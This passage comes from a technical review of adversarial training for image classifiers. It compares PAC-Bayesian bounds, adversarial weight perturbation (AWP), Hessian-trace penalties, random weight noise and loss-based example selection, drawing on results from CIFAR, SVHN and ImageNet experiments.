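The looseness comes from particular choices, and PAC-Bayesian bounds can be much tighter. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, centred the prior on the network's random initial weights instead of zero. They then minimized the bound itself over both the weights and the noise, with a separate noise level for each weight so that unimportant weights could have a lot. For small networks on a two-class version of MNIST, the divergence fell to between 5,144 and 8,558, and the bound on the clean error was between 16% and 22%. The noisy networks' real test error was about 3.4%. When they trained a network on random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound to 135%, which guarantees nothing, as it should for a network that had only memorized.

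Their success also depended on a tighter formula than the one Wu and colleagues use, which would still give a complexity term of about 1.3 with 50,000 images and a divergence of 5,144.

There are similar results for adversarial error. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports bounds below 1, but for an averaged risk, the chance that a model misclassifies an image under a randomly drawn alteration. This risk is easier to bound than the error under the worst alteration, which adversarial training and AWP try to reduce. In 2024, Mustafa and colleagues, whose work Xu and Zhang cite, published non-vacuous bounds for the adversarial risk of stochastic networks. So the theory can give informative bounds on robust error when researchers design the noise for that purpose, but AWP does not use noise designed this way.

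### Minimizing a bound directly

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, describe AWP as "only loosely connected" to its bound and set out to train on a bound itself. They start from a version without the square root:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho_{\text{new}}(w+u)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho(w+u)\big] + \frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P) + C$$

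Here $\rho$ is again the adversarial loss, $b$ is a constant that usually grows in proportion to the number of images, and $C$ doesn't depend on the noise or the weights. The prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The noise is also Gaussian, with a separate variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each weight $i$.

For small noise, a second-order expansion gives the average training loss. The terms with odd powers of the noise vanish, because positive and negative noise are equally likely, and what remains is

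$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho(w+u)\big] \approx \rho(w) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 H_{ii}$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss along weight $i$, a diagonal entry of the Hessian. The analyst is free to choose the noise, and the best choice balances this rise in loss against the divergence, which penalizes narrow noise:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{1 + b\,\sigma_0^2 H_{ii}}$$

Weights along which the loss is sharply curved get little noise, and weights along which it is flat keep nearly the full variance of the prior. Substituting these variances turns the curvature part of the bound into $\frac{1}{2b}\sum_i \ln(1 + b\sigma_0^2 H_{ii})$. Wang and colleagues then replace $\ln(1+x)$ with $x$, which leaves the training objective

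$$\rho(w) + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2b\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

The middle term is ordinary weight decay. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so it measures curvature averaged over all directions. This derivation therefore supports average-case flatness but gives no special weight to the single worst direction, which AWP searches for.

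Replacing $\ln(1+x)$ with $x$ keeps the bound valid, because $\ln(1+x)$ never exceeds $x$, but the approximation isn't always accurate. With $b = 50{,}000$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 1/1024$, a weight with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.49 to the sum instead of 0.40, and a weight with curvature 1 contributes 49 instead of 3.9. The simplified objective therefore penalizes very sharp weights much more than the logarithmic form does.

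### Only the top layer

Computing the trace for every layer of a large network is too expensive, and Wang and colleagues found that random estimates of it were too noisy to train on. They penalize only the trace for the last layer, which has an exact formula. For an attacked image $x'$, let $f(x')$ be the input to the last layer and $p_k$ the predicted probability of class $k$. Then

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H_{\text{top}}) = \|f(x')\|^2 \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

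If $\|f(x')\|^2 = 10$ and the network assigns 50% probability to each of two classes, the trace is 5. At 90% and 10% it is 1.8, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.2. The trace doesn't depend on the label, so a confident wrong answer lowers the penalty as much as a confident right one, and only the loss itself discourages wrong answers. For TRADES, the penalty is the trace for the clean image plus the trade-off factor times the trace for the attacked image.

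Wang and colleagues give two reasons to expect an effect on the other layers. On a toy problem with 500 points and a three-layer network, penalizing the top layer reduced the whole network's trace almost as much as penalizing every layer, after about 60 epochs. They also proved that, in ReLU networks, the largest entry of a matrix that determines one layer's trace is at most the corresponding entry for the layer above times the square of a weight norm. These squared norms multiply from layer to layer, so the bound can become very loose in a deep network. The proof also doesn't cover the vision transformers they tested, which aren't plain ReLU networks.

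The results are nonetheless good, particularly on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy under two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. All the networks were pretrained on a larger image collection, and the CIFAR runs also used a million generated images. Hybrid-L16 combines a transformer with convolutional layers.

| Data set | Base method | Network | No addition | AWP | Trace penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
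| CIFAR-10 | AT | ViT-L16 | 60.8% | 62.4% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | ViT-L16 | 31.7% | 32.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | Hybrid-L16 | 30.6% | 32.1% | 34.1% |
| ImageNet | AT | ViT-B16 | 39.0% | 39.5% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet | AT | ViT-L16 | 44.1% | 44.0% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet | TRADES | ViT-L16 | 40.9% | 43.2% | 48.9% |

The standard error is at most 0.5 points on CIFAR and 0.2 on ImageNet, so AWP and the trace penalty are about level in the first two rows and far apart in the last three. AWP barely improved AT on ImageNet, which suggests that its gains on small images and convolutional networks don't automatically carry over. In the last row, the trace penalty lowered clean accuracy from 77.8% to 70.1%. A smaller trade-off factor raised it to 78.7%, with a robust accuracy of 46.7%.

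The penalty also slows training only slightly. A ViT-L16 trained on CIFAR-10 processed 5.2 images per second per chip with the trace penalty, 3.7 with AWP and 5.5 with neither. AWP's slowdown here is much larger than the 8% in the original paper.

The best trace coefficient found by tuning is surprisingly close to the one the theory suggests. The derivation multiplies the trace by $\sigma_0^2/2$, and Wang and colleagues suggest setting $\sigma_0^2$ to one over the number of input features. A ViT-L16 has 1,024 input features, which gives a coefficient of 0.00049. The best value they found by tuning on ImageNet was 0.0005, but accuracy barely changed between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the match may be luck.

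The bound is still too loose to be informative. A ViT-L16 has roughly 300 million weights, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. If $b$ equals the number of images and the weights keep roughly the variance of the prior, the weight-decay term alone is about 120, while a network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of 6.9. The theory led to a good penalty, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

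### Second-order statistics of the weights

Jin and colleagues question another assumption, that the noise in different weights is independent. They introduced their method, S2O (second-order statistics optimization), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (2022), and the 2026 version has a tighter robust bound and more experiments. Let $R_l$ be the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$. The complexity term of the new bound contains

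$$-\sum_l \ln\det R_l$$

and a product that grows with the largest eigenvalues of related matrices for the rows and columns of the weights. For two weights with correlation $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$. The penalty is 0 for independent noise, 0.29 for $c = 0.5$ and 1.66 for $c = 0.9$.

Every part of the bound that depends on the correlations is smallest when the correlations are zero. This weakens the argument for S2O, because the analyst chooses the noise in a PAC-Bayesian bound and could choose independent noise for any network. To make the correlations a property of the network, Jin and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the peak of a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian.

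The approximation then needs several shortcuts. S2O splits each layer's Hessian into one factor for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs, and keeps only the input factor. It replaces the determinant and eigenvalues with a sum of squared entries, and penalizes only the last layer. In practice, S2O adds a penalty to the adversarial loss for correlations among the last layer's inputs, on both clean and attacked images.

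The underlying bound also does little to explain the robust generalization gap. It builds on work by Xiao and colleagues, whose bound for adversarial error replaces the largest image length $B$ in the clean-error bound with $B+\epsilon$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so $B$ is about 55, while $\epsilon$ is usually 0.5 for $L_2$ attacks. For the same weights, this raises the main part of the complexity term by less than 1%, which is too small to explain why the gap grows from under 10 points in ordinary training to about 41 in adversarial training.

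S2O does help as a training method. On CIFAR-10, it raised the PGD-20 accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 52.77% to 55.11% and its clean accuracy from 82.41% to 83.65%, while each epoch took about 19% longer. The gain under AutoAttack was about half as large, from 47.1% to 48.3%. The gap between training and test accuracy under PGD-20 narrowed from 9.6 points to 6.4, and about three quarters of that came from better test accuracy. Tripling the penalty shrank the gap further, to 5.1 points, but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 46.5%, below that of plain AT.

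Jin and colleagues also combined S2O with AWP. These are their AutoAttack results with TRADES:

| Data set and network | TRADES | With S2O | With AWP | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 52.7% | 54.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 26.9% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 29.9% |

AWP adds more than twice as much as S2O in every row, even though S2O has the more elaborate theory. Adding S2O to AWP helps in two cases and slightly hurts in the third. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, S2O improved AT by 2.1 points on the larger transformer but did not improve it on the smaller one.

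### A bound that changes during training

All these bounds describe a finished network, but robust overfitting develops during training. In a 2026 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), Xu and Zhang derive a bound for each stage of training. Training computes gradients on small batches, so the weights keep jittering around a point. Xu and Zhang use this jitter as the noise in the bound.

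Their central quantity is the curvature-weighted variance:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i \sigma_i^2$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue of the Hessian of the adversarial loss, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weights along the matching direction. The term containing them gives the average rise in loss that the jitter causes. The same jitter raises the loss much more along a sharp direction than along a flat one, where it has almost no effect. The bound also contains the divergence from the prior, which grows as the jitter narrows, and bias terms for weights whose average position is not at the local minimum.

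The learning rate $\eta$ limits how sharp the occupied region can be. On a one-dimensional loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and the weight runs away. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, relaxes the limit to

$$\lambda_i < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

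where $\kappa$ is the share carried over. With the usual $\kappa = 0.9$, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharp regions, and each drop opens them up.

While the weights jitter steadily around one point, each direction contributes

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{c_i}{2 - \eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)}$$

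where $c_i$ is the variance of the batch gradients along that direction. Take a direction with curvature 20. When the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, its contribution falls from $1.06c_i$ to $0.05c_i$, which fits the sudden improvement in robust accuracy at that moment. If the curvature then quadruples and the gradient variance doubles, the contribution rises about 2.4 times, which fits the slow decline that follows.

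### What the measurements found

Xu and Zhang measured those growth factors on a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 100 and 150 of plain AT, the largest eigenvalues rose about fourfold and the gradient variance about twofold, while robust test error climbed. Sharpness kept rising after the second learning-rate drop, whereas in ordinary training the largest eigenvalues and the gradient variance both fell almost to zero at that stage.

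AWP limited the growth of both the eigenvalues and the gradient variance, and so limited the curvature-weighted variance. This is the most direct evidence that AWP affects the curvature of the adversarial loss. But the bias terms gradually drifted apart, and Xu and Zhang take this and the high training loss as a sign of underfitting. They ran AWP only at $\gamma = 0.01$, twice the usual value, so a smaller $\gamma$ might fit the training data better.

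They also argue that fitting attacked images requires some sharpness, in which case a uniform penalty on curvature must hinder that fitting. For a small attack with an $L_2$ limit, the adversarial loss is roughly the clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the length of the input gradient, and the added term contributes positive curvature. The proof is much weaker for the per-pixel limit used in their experiments, because the extra curvature comes only from pixel values at which the gradient is exactly zero, and a typical image may have none.

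A weakness of their explanation of robust overfitting is that curvature nearly cancels out of the formula for $\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$, because the weights vary less in sharper directions. In the example above, doubling the gradient variance multiplies $\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$ by 2, while quadrupling the curvature multiplies it by only 1.2. By this account, AWP's effect on gradient noise could matter more than its effect on sharpness, unless the eigenvalues are close to the stability limit.

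The batch-size experiments are also a problem for the explanation. Larger batches reduce gradient noise and therefore the curvature-weighted variance, so they should reduce robust overfitting, but Xu and Zhang found that they made it worse. They attribute this to the divergence term, which grows when the jitter is narrow. In their main experiment, however, that term stayed roughly constant within each stage while overfitting developed. The explanation is hard to refute if it can rely on whichever term fits the result.

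### Assumptions and omissions

The derivation assumes that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution and that the loss is close to quadratic around them. The formula for steady jitter also requires positive curvature in every direction and gradient noise whose main directions match those of the Hessian. Xu and Zhang checked this match and found that it holds well for AT and AWP in the directions they measured. After a drop in the learning rate, they treat the learning rate and the Hessian as fixed over short stretches of training. The general bound requires a loss with an upper limit, and cross-entropy has none, although they point to related theory for unbounded losses.

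Like the earlier loss plots, their Hessian uses fixed adversarial images, so the measured eigenvalues may understate how sharp the true adversarial loss is.

The estimates cover only the 20 sharpest of about 11.2 million directions and exclude any with negative curvature. They also omit the training loss, the error of the quadratic approximation and a constant. Xu and Zhang use the results to follow trends, not as calibrated values of the full bound. The full value would be far too large to be informative. With their settings, the bound includes the squared norm of the average weights divided by about 0.22, so a norm of only 10 would add about 450 to the limit on the loss.

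## Must the weight perturbation be adversarial, or would random noise do?

Random noise in the weights can make a network more robust, but in adversarial training AWP improves robustness more and takes less computation. A random perturbation has to be at least a hundred times as large as an adversarial one to raise the loss by the same amount, and perturbations that large make training difficult. The two kinds of perturbation also work in combination.

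### Why a random direction misses the sharp ones

The weights of a PreAct ResNet-18 can move in 11.2 million independent directions. The loss rises steeply along a few of them and hardly at all along the rest. A random shift is spread over all of them, so its component along any one direction, including that of the gradient, is typically $1/\sqrt{11{,}200{,}000}$ of its length, or about 1/3,300. The shift is also as likely to go down the gradient as up it.

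For random shifts $u$ of length $r$ in a network with $d$ weights, the effect of the slope therefore cancels on average, leaving only the curvature:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho(w+u)\big] - \rho(w) \approx \frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{d}$$

The last fraction is the mean of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. The worst shift of the same length can raise the loss by up to

$$r\,\|g\| + \frac{r^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

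where $g$ is the gradient and $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue. AWP's single step follows the gradient. Near a minimum, the gradient already leans toward the sharp directions, because the slope along each direction is its curvature times the distance from the minimum.

The average curvature of the loss across weight directions can be tiny. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and measured a Hessian trace of 4,128 for the ordinary loss. Averaged over roughly 21 million weights, that is about 0.0002 per direction. If the sharpest direction had a curvature of 100, random noise would have to be about 700 times as long as a shift along that direction to raise the loss by the same amount.

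On a quadratic loss, where the curvature is constant, random noise also has no average effect on the update, because the gradients at $w+u$ and $w-u$ average to the gradient at $w$. Noise therefore steers training toward flat regions only where the curvature varies. AWP always shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss, so it changes the update even on a quadratic loss.

### The original comparison

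In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random weight perturbations between 0.0001 and 2 times the size of the weights. These flattened the adversarial loss only when they were at least 0.6 times the size of the weights. A random perturbation as large as the weights produced about the same flatness as an AWP perturbation 200 times smaller ($\gamma = 0.005$).

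Random noise did not clearly improve robustness at any size. Robust test accuracy hardly changed with noise up to 0.3. It fell from 0.6, where the network could no longer learn its training images well and its robust accuracy on them dropped severely. Noise large enough to flatten the loss was too large to train with. AWP improved robust test accuracy at much smaller sizes, from 0.001 to 0.01.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, found a similar ratio in ordinary training. In a trained ResNet-18, random noise needed about 100 times the norm of SAM's shift to raise the clean loss by the same amount.

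Li and colleagues also tested whether the perturbation's direction matters when its size stays the same. SAM normally computes the perturbation and the update on the same batch of images. When they used a different batch for each, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.5% to 78.3%, close to the 78.1% reached without any perturbation. A small perturbation apparently helps only if its direction suits the batch used for the update.

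### Was the comparison fair to random noise?

Wu and colleagues tried a wide range of perturbation sizes and measured both random and adversarial perturbations relative to the weights, so a poor choice of size can't explain the result. But they say only that the random method samples a random direction. They don't mention averaging over several draws or increasing the noise gradually, either of which might have made large noise easier to train with.

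Li and colleagues tried two improvements to random weight noise in ordinary training. The first averages the gradients at the noisy and original weights, which keeps training stable under larger noise. The second adds less noise to weights whose recent gradients were large. This is almost the reverse of AWP, which moves the weights furthest where the gradient is large.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, plain random noise raised clean accuracy from 76.6% to 76.8%, SAM raised it to 77.2%, and noise with both improvements raised it to 78.0%. The improved method needs two gradients per update, like SAM, but can compute them in parallel. It also uses two batches per update, which may give it an advantage, but it still beat SAM on CIFAR-100 with a single batch, 81.1% to 80.5%.

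Random noise saves much less computation in adversarial training. Training with ten-step PGD takes 11 passes per batch, to which one draw of random noise adds none and AWP adds only one. That small saving would be worthwhile only if random noise came close to AWP's robustness, and in the original comparison it didn't.

### Noise in opposite pairs

Zhang, Li and Ju suspected that plain noise fails because single draws are too erratic. For a shift $u$, the loss changes by approximately $g\cdot u + \tfrac{1}{2}u^{\top}Hu$. The slope term $g\cdot u$ averages to zero over many draws, but in a single draw it can hide the curvature term. Their method, noise stability optimization, uses each draw in both directions:

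$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\rho(w+u) + \rho(w-u)\big] \approx \rho(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top}Hu$$

At each update, the program draws Gaussian noise $u$, computes the gradients at $w+u$ and $w-u$, and applies their average to the original weights $w$. The slope terms cancel exactly, and the remaining term penalizes the trace of the Hessian. The trace measures average-case flatness, which tracked robust test loss more closely than worst-case flatness did in earlier experiments.

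The pairing matters more than the extra computation. With the same number of gradients, opposite pairs gave test accuracy 3.6% higher on average than two independent draws. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on six image data sets and found their method was 0.6 to 2.0 points more accurate than SAM with equal computation. On CIFAR-10, their method reduced the trace to 1,728, compared with 2,429 for SAM. Its advantage over ordinary training is less consistent. On one data set, Caltech-256, ordinary training reached 80.0% and the new method 78.1%.

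These accuracies are all on clean images, so they don't show how the method would compare with AWP under attack. A fair comparison would be easy to set up, because if PGD attacked the images once at the original weights, a pair of shifts would need 12 passes per batch, the same number as AWP.

### Small noise and large noise

Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of perturbation on a task that should favor random noise, which is making a network tolerate the random errors that analog chips introduce when storing its weights. The team trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with either random noise or SAM, then added random noise to the weights after training. The table shows clean accuracy at each noise level, using the best training settings for that level. Noise levels are relative to the largest weight in each filter. In the last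 two columns, the weight perturbation used in training started at zero and grew.

| Noise in the finished weights | No training shift | Random, constant | SAM, constant | Random, growing | SAM, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 71.0% | 66.5% | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 61.4% | 53.6% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

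Training with adversarial shifts prepared the network for small random errors better than training with random noise did, but random noise was clearly better for large errors. Jacobson and colleagues traced SAM's weakness to the start of training. A large adversarial shift quickly drives the weights into a flat region where the loss is still high and the gradients are small, so learning stalls. Increasing the shift during training avoids part of this problem, and it raised SAM's best radius from 0.3 to 1.0.

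AWP might benefit from the same schedule, since it also makes training difficult when $\gamma$ is large. However, the evidence for growing the shifts during training is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tried two such schedules for paired noise and found no significant improvement, though they fine-tuned pretrained networks, which start from a much better point.

### Noise levels that the network learns

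*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) reports in an appendix that adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a pretrained CIFAR-10 network did not significantly improve its robustness. Stronger noise lowered its accuracy under attack.

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, instead trained the network with noise and let it learn how much each layer should have. The weights of layer $l$ become

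$$\tilde{w}_l = w_l + \alpha_l\,\eta_l$$

where $\eta_l$ is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. The noise level $\alpha_l$ is a single number per layer that starts at 0.25 and changes by gradient descent along with the weights. PGD attacks the noisy network, and the update minimizes the average of the clean and adversarial losses. The noise needs no gradient pass of its own.

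Training needs both the attack and noise in the network during the attack. In ordinary training, without an attack, all the noise levels shrank below 0.01. When PGD attacked the network with its noise turned off, one layer's level grew to 5.9 and robust accuracy was only 18%. When the noise stayed on during the attack, the first five layers of a ResNet-20 settled at levels between 0.05 and 0.77, and the later layers at 0.03 or less. Random noise may therefore work poorly when every layer gets the same relative amount, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

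Rakin and colleagues also left the noise on during testing. The table shows the robust accuracy of the same trained networks on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD, first with the noise on and then with it off.

| Network | Plain AT | Learned noise, on | Learned noise, off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
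| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

Every network beats plain AT with the noise on, but only ResNet-56 does with it off. In most cases, then, the gain depended on noise during the attack rather than on training having produced more robust weights. Such noise can mislead an attacker because each PGD step follows the gradient of one random version of the network, and the next version may respond differently.

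Rakin and colleagues argue against this explanation. Their networks still beat plain AT when PGD took 100 steps, and attacks transferred about equally well in both directions between a noisy network and a plain one. A more direct test would average the gradient over many draws of the noise at every attack step.

AWP doesn't have this ambiguity because its trained network contains no noise. The gains aren't directly comparable, because the ResNet-20 has only 270,000 weights and the attack was weaker than the PGD-20 used for AWP.

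### Expanding the noise in a Taylor series

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, provide the most useful comparison, because they tested random noise, AWP and both together under the same attacks. They start from TRADES and draw one small Gaussian shift $u$ per batch, with a standard deviation of 0.01. PGD attacks the network at the shifted weights. For the update, they approximate the noisy network's output by a Taylor series in the weights:

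$$f_{w+u}(x) \approx f_w(x) + f_w'(x)^{\top}u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top}f_w''(x)\,u$$

TRADES penalizes how much the first term differs between clean and attacked images. The new method adds the same kind of penalty for the other two terms, so that noise changes the network's outputs similarly on both versions of an image.

The extra terms are better understood as penalties that the Taylor expansion suggests. Jin and colleagues cite Jensen's inequality to present the sum of these penalties as an upper bound on the noisy loss, but the inequality applies to averages and the Taylor series is a sum, so convexity alone doesn't guarantee the bound.

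The derivatives are expensive. On a WRN-34-10, an epoch took 2,362 seconds instead of 1,666 for TRADES, an increase of 42%, and memory use doubled. Using only the first-order penalty still added 30% to the time. These are the results on that network, with a standard deviation below 0.4 points over three runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
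|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.0% | 60.2% | 26.9% |
| With Taylor penalties | 86.0% | 58.5% | 54.2% | 62.9% | 27.9% |
| With AWP | 85.2% | 59.6% | 56.2% | 60.4% | 28.6% |
| With both | 86.1% | 61.5% | 57.4% | 64.7% | 30.2% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.2 points and increases training time by roughly 8%, while the Taylor penalties raise it by 1.2 points and increase training time by 42%. AWP also leads under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, but by a smaller margin. The Taylor penalties raise clean accuracy more, particularly on CIFAR-100, where they add 2.7 points and AWP adds almost none.

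### Using both

AWP and the Taylor penalties seem to do different jobs, because their gains roughly add up when they are combined. On CIFAR-10, the two together gain 4.4 points under AutoAttack, which equals the sum of their separate gains. On CIFAR-100, they gain 3.3 points together, slightly more than the sum of 2.7.

The combination should take about one and a half times as long to train as TRADES. Running AWP's search for longer would probably achieve less, since further rounds brought little improvement.

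Jin and colleagues added the Taylor penalties to AWP in five other settings, and AutoAttack accuracy rose each time. The gain was 1.7 points on MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and between 0.4 and 0.7 on three data sets under the $L_2$ limit. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, it was only 0.2 points, too little to justify the extra training time.

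## Which training examples should the weight perturbation act on?

AWP computes its weight shift from every image in the batch, but it seems to need only the images with low adversarial loss to stop robust overfitting. Methods that select images this way, or by a related measure, usually beat AWP by about one point or less under AutoAttack, though some of their PGD results show much larger gains. Researchers disagree about whether easy or hard images cause robust overfitting, partly because they define "easy" differently.

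### The loss-range experiment

Yu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 several times, each time computing the weight shift only from attacked images whose current loss fell within a chosen range. Using low-loss images was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while using high-loss images didn't stop it and also lowered robust accuracy under PGD-20. They conclude that weight perturbation works by keeping the network from memorizing easy images, and does harm when it acts on images the network hasn't learned yet.

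In ordinary AWP, high-loss images probably influence the weight perturbation most. If the network assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's score has size $1-p$. An image with a loss of 0.1 has $p = 0.90$ and a gradient of about 0.1, while an image with a loss of 3 has $p = 0.05$ and a gradient of 0.95. The gradient with respect to the weights also depends on other factors, but high-loss images will tend to contribute most to the batch average. If Yu and colleagues are right, the perturbation should not be based mainly on these images.

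### Robust Weight Perturbation

Robust Weight Perturbation adds a loss threshold $c$ to AWP. After PGD has attacked the batch, the program sets the shift $v$ to zero and repeats the following steps up to ten times.

1. Find the images whose loss at the shifted weights $w+v$ is at most $c$.
2. If there are none, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the gradient of those images' loss to $v$, and rescale $v$ to the length $\gamma\|w\|$.

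Suppose three images have losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.5, and the threshold is 1.7. The first two are below the threshold, so they determine the first perturbation step. If that step raises the losses to 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7, only the first image is still below the threshold, and it alone determines the next step. The training update then uses the whole batch at the shifted weights, as in AWP.

Because of the rescaling, the shift has either its full length or none, so the threshold controls whether there is a shift and its direction, but not its size. A threshold of zero gives plain adversarial training, while an unlimited threshold computes the shift from every image, as in AWP. In one-step training, Lin and colleagues instead adapted the size, giving early layers larger shifts than late ones.

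Yu and colleagues set the threshold to 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and to 4.0 for CIFAR-100. A loss of 1.7 means that the network gives the correct label a probability of 18%, so "low-loss" images include some that it misclassifies. On CIFAR-100, a loss of 4.0 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, barely above the 1% of a blind guess. Few images exceed that threshold once the network has learned anything, so the method is close to AWP there. The results under PGD-20, from the best checkpoint of a PreAct ResNet-18, fit this reading:

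| Data set | Limit | AWP | Robust Weight Perturbation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | per pixel | 55.54% | 58.55% | 3.01 |
| SVHN | per pixel | 59.49% | 61.15% | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | per pixel | 30.89% | 31.17% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | 72.72% | 74.47% | 1.75 |
| SVHN | $L_2$ | 72.80% | 73.35% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_2$ | 45.63% | 45.71% | 0.08 |

Robust accuracy rose with the number of weight steps up to about seven and then levelled off. For AWP, Wu and colleagues found that extra steps made almost no difference. Later steps may matter in this method because the selected group changes from step to step. However, ten weight steps nearly double the computation of plain adversarial training. The stopping rule saves time early in training, when losses are high, but it saves less later, when nearly every batch will start with some low-loss images.

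### The gain under stronger attacks

Yu and colleagues also trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them with several attacks. One was Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, which is designed to raise the highest wrong score above the correct one instead of raising the cross-entropy loss. Each cell gives the accuracy with AWP and then with Robust Weight Perturbation.

| Base method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
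|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.67% → 86.86% | 58.57% → 62.87% | 55.78% → 56.62% | 53.63% → 54.61% |
| TRADES | 84.55% → 86.14% | 59.20% → 60.45% | 55.92% → 58.07% | 55.32% → 57.20% |
| RST | 88.01% → 88.87% | 63.67% → 64.11% | 60.55% → 62.03% | 59.80% → 60.36% |

For plain AT, the gain is 4.3 points under PGD-20, 0.8 under C&W and 1.0 under AutoAttack, so more than three quarters of the apparent improvement disappears under the stronger attacks. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 leaves the accuracy at 62.87%, so the number of steps doesn't limit the attack. The more likely cause is the loss that PGD maximizes. When a network spreads its probability over many wrong labels, the cross-entropy gradient raises all their scores together, whereas C&W concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong label. Training that keeps the loss on easy images high may well produce such spread-out predictions.

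For TRADES, by contrast, the gain under AutoAttack (1.9 points) exceeds the gain under PGD-20, so the method does more than weaken PGD. But the AWP baseline of 55.3% is low. Three other groups obtained 56.1% to 56.2% for TRADES with AWP on the same architecture, and using their results as the baseline would reduce the gain to about one point. For plain AT, published results for AWP on this network range from 53.6% to 55.7%, and Robust Weight Perturbation reports 54.6%, which falls inside that range.

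*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022), from the same research group, describes a more extreme case, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps losses from becoming too low in one of two ways. The simpler one, loss scaling, scales every loss below 1.5 up to 1.5, so an image with a loss of 0.1 has 15 times its usual influence on the update. On a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this nearly eliminated robust overfitting, with accuracy under PGD-20 of 56.90% at the best checkpoint and 56.87% at the last. Under AutoAttack, however, accuracy was only 28.1%, compared with 48.0% for plain AT. On SVHN, a wide network trained with loss scaling scored 79.0% under PGD-20 and 34.7% under AutoAttack.

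Yu and colleagues expected this weakness and used loss scaling only to test their explanation of overfitting. The result is still a reason for caution about the evidence, because robust overfitting measured with PGD can disappear while the network becomes much less robust.

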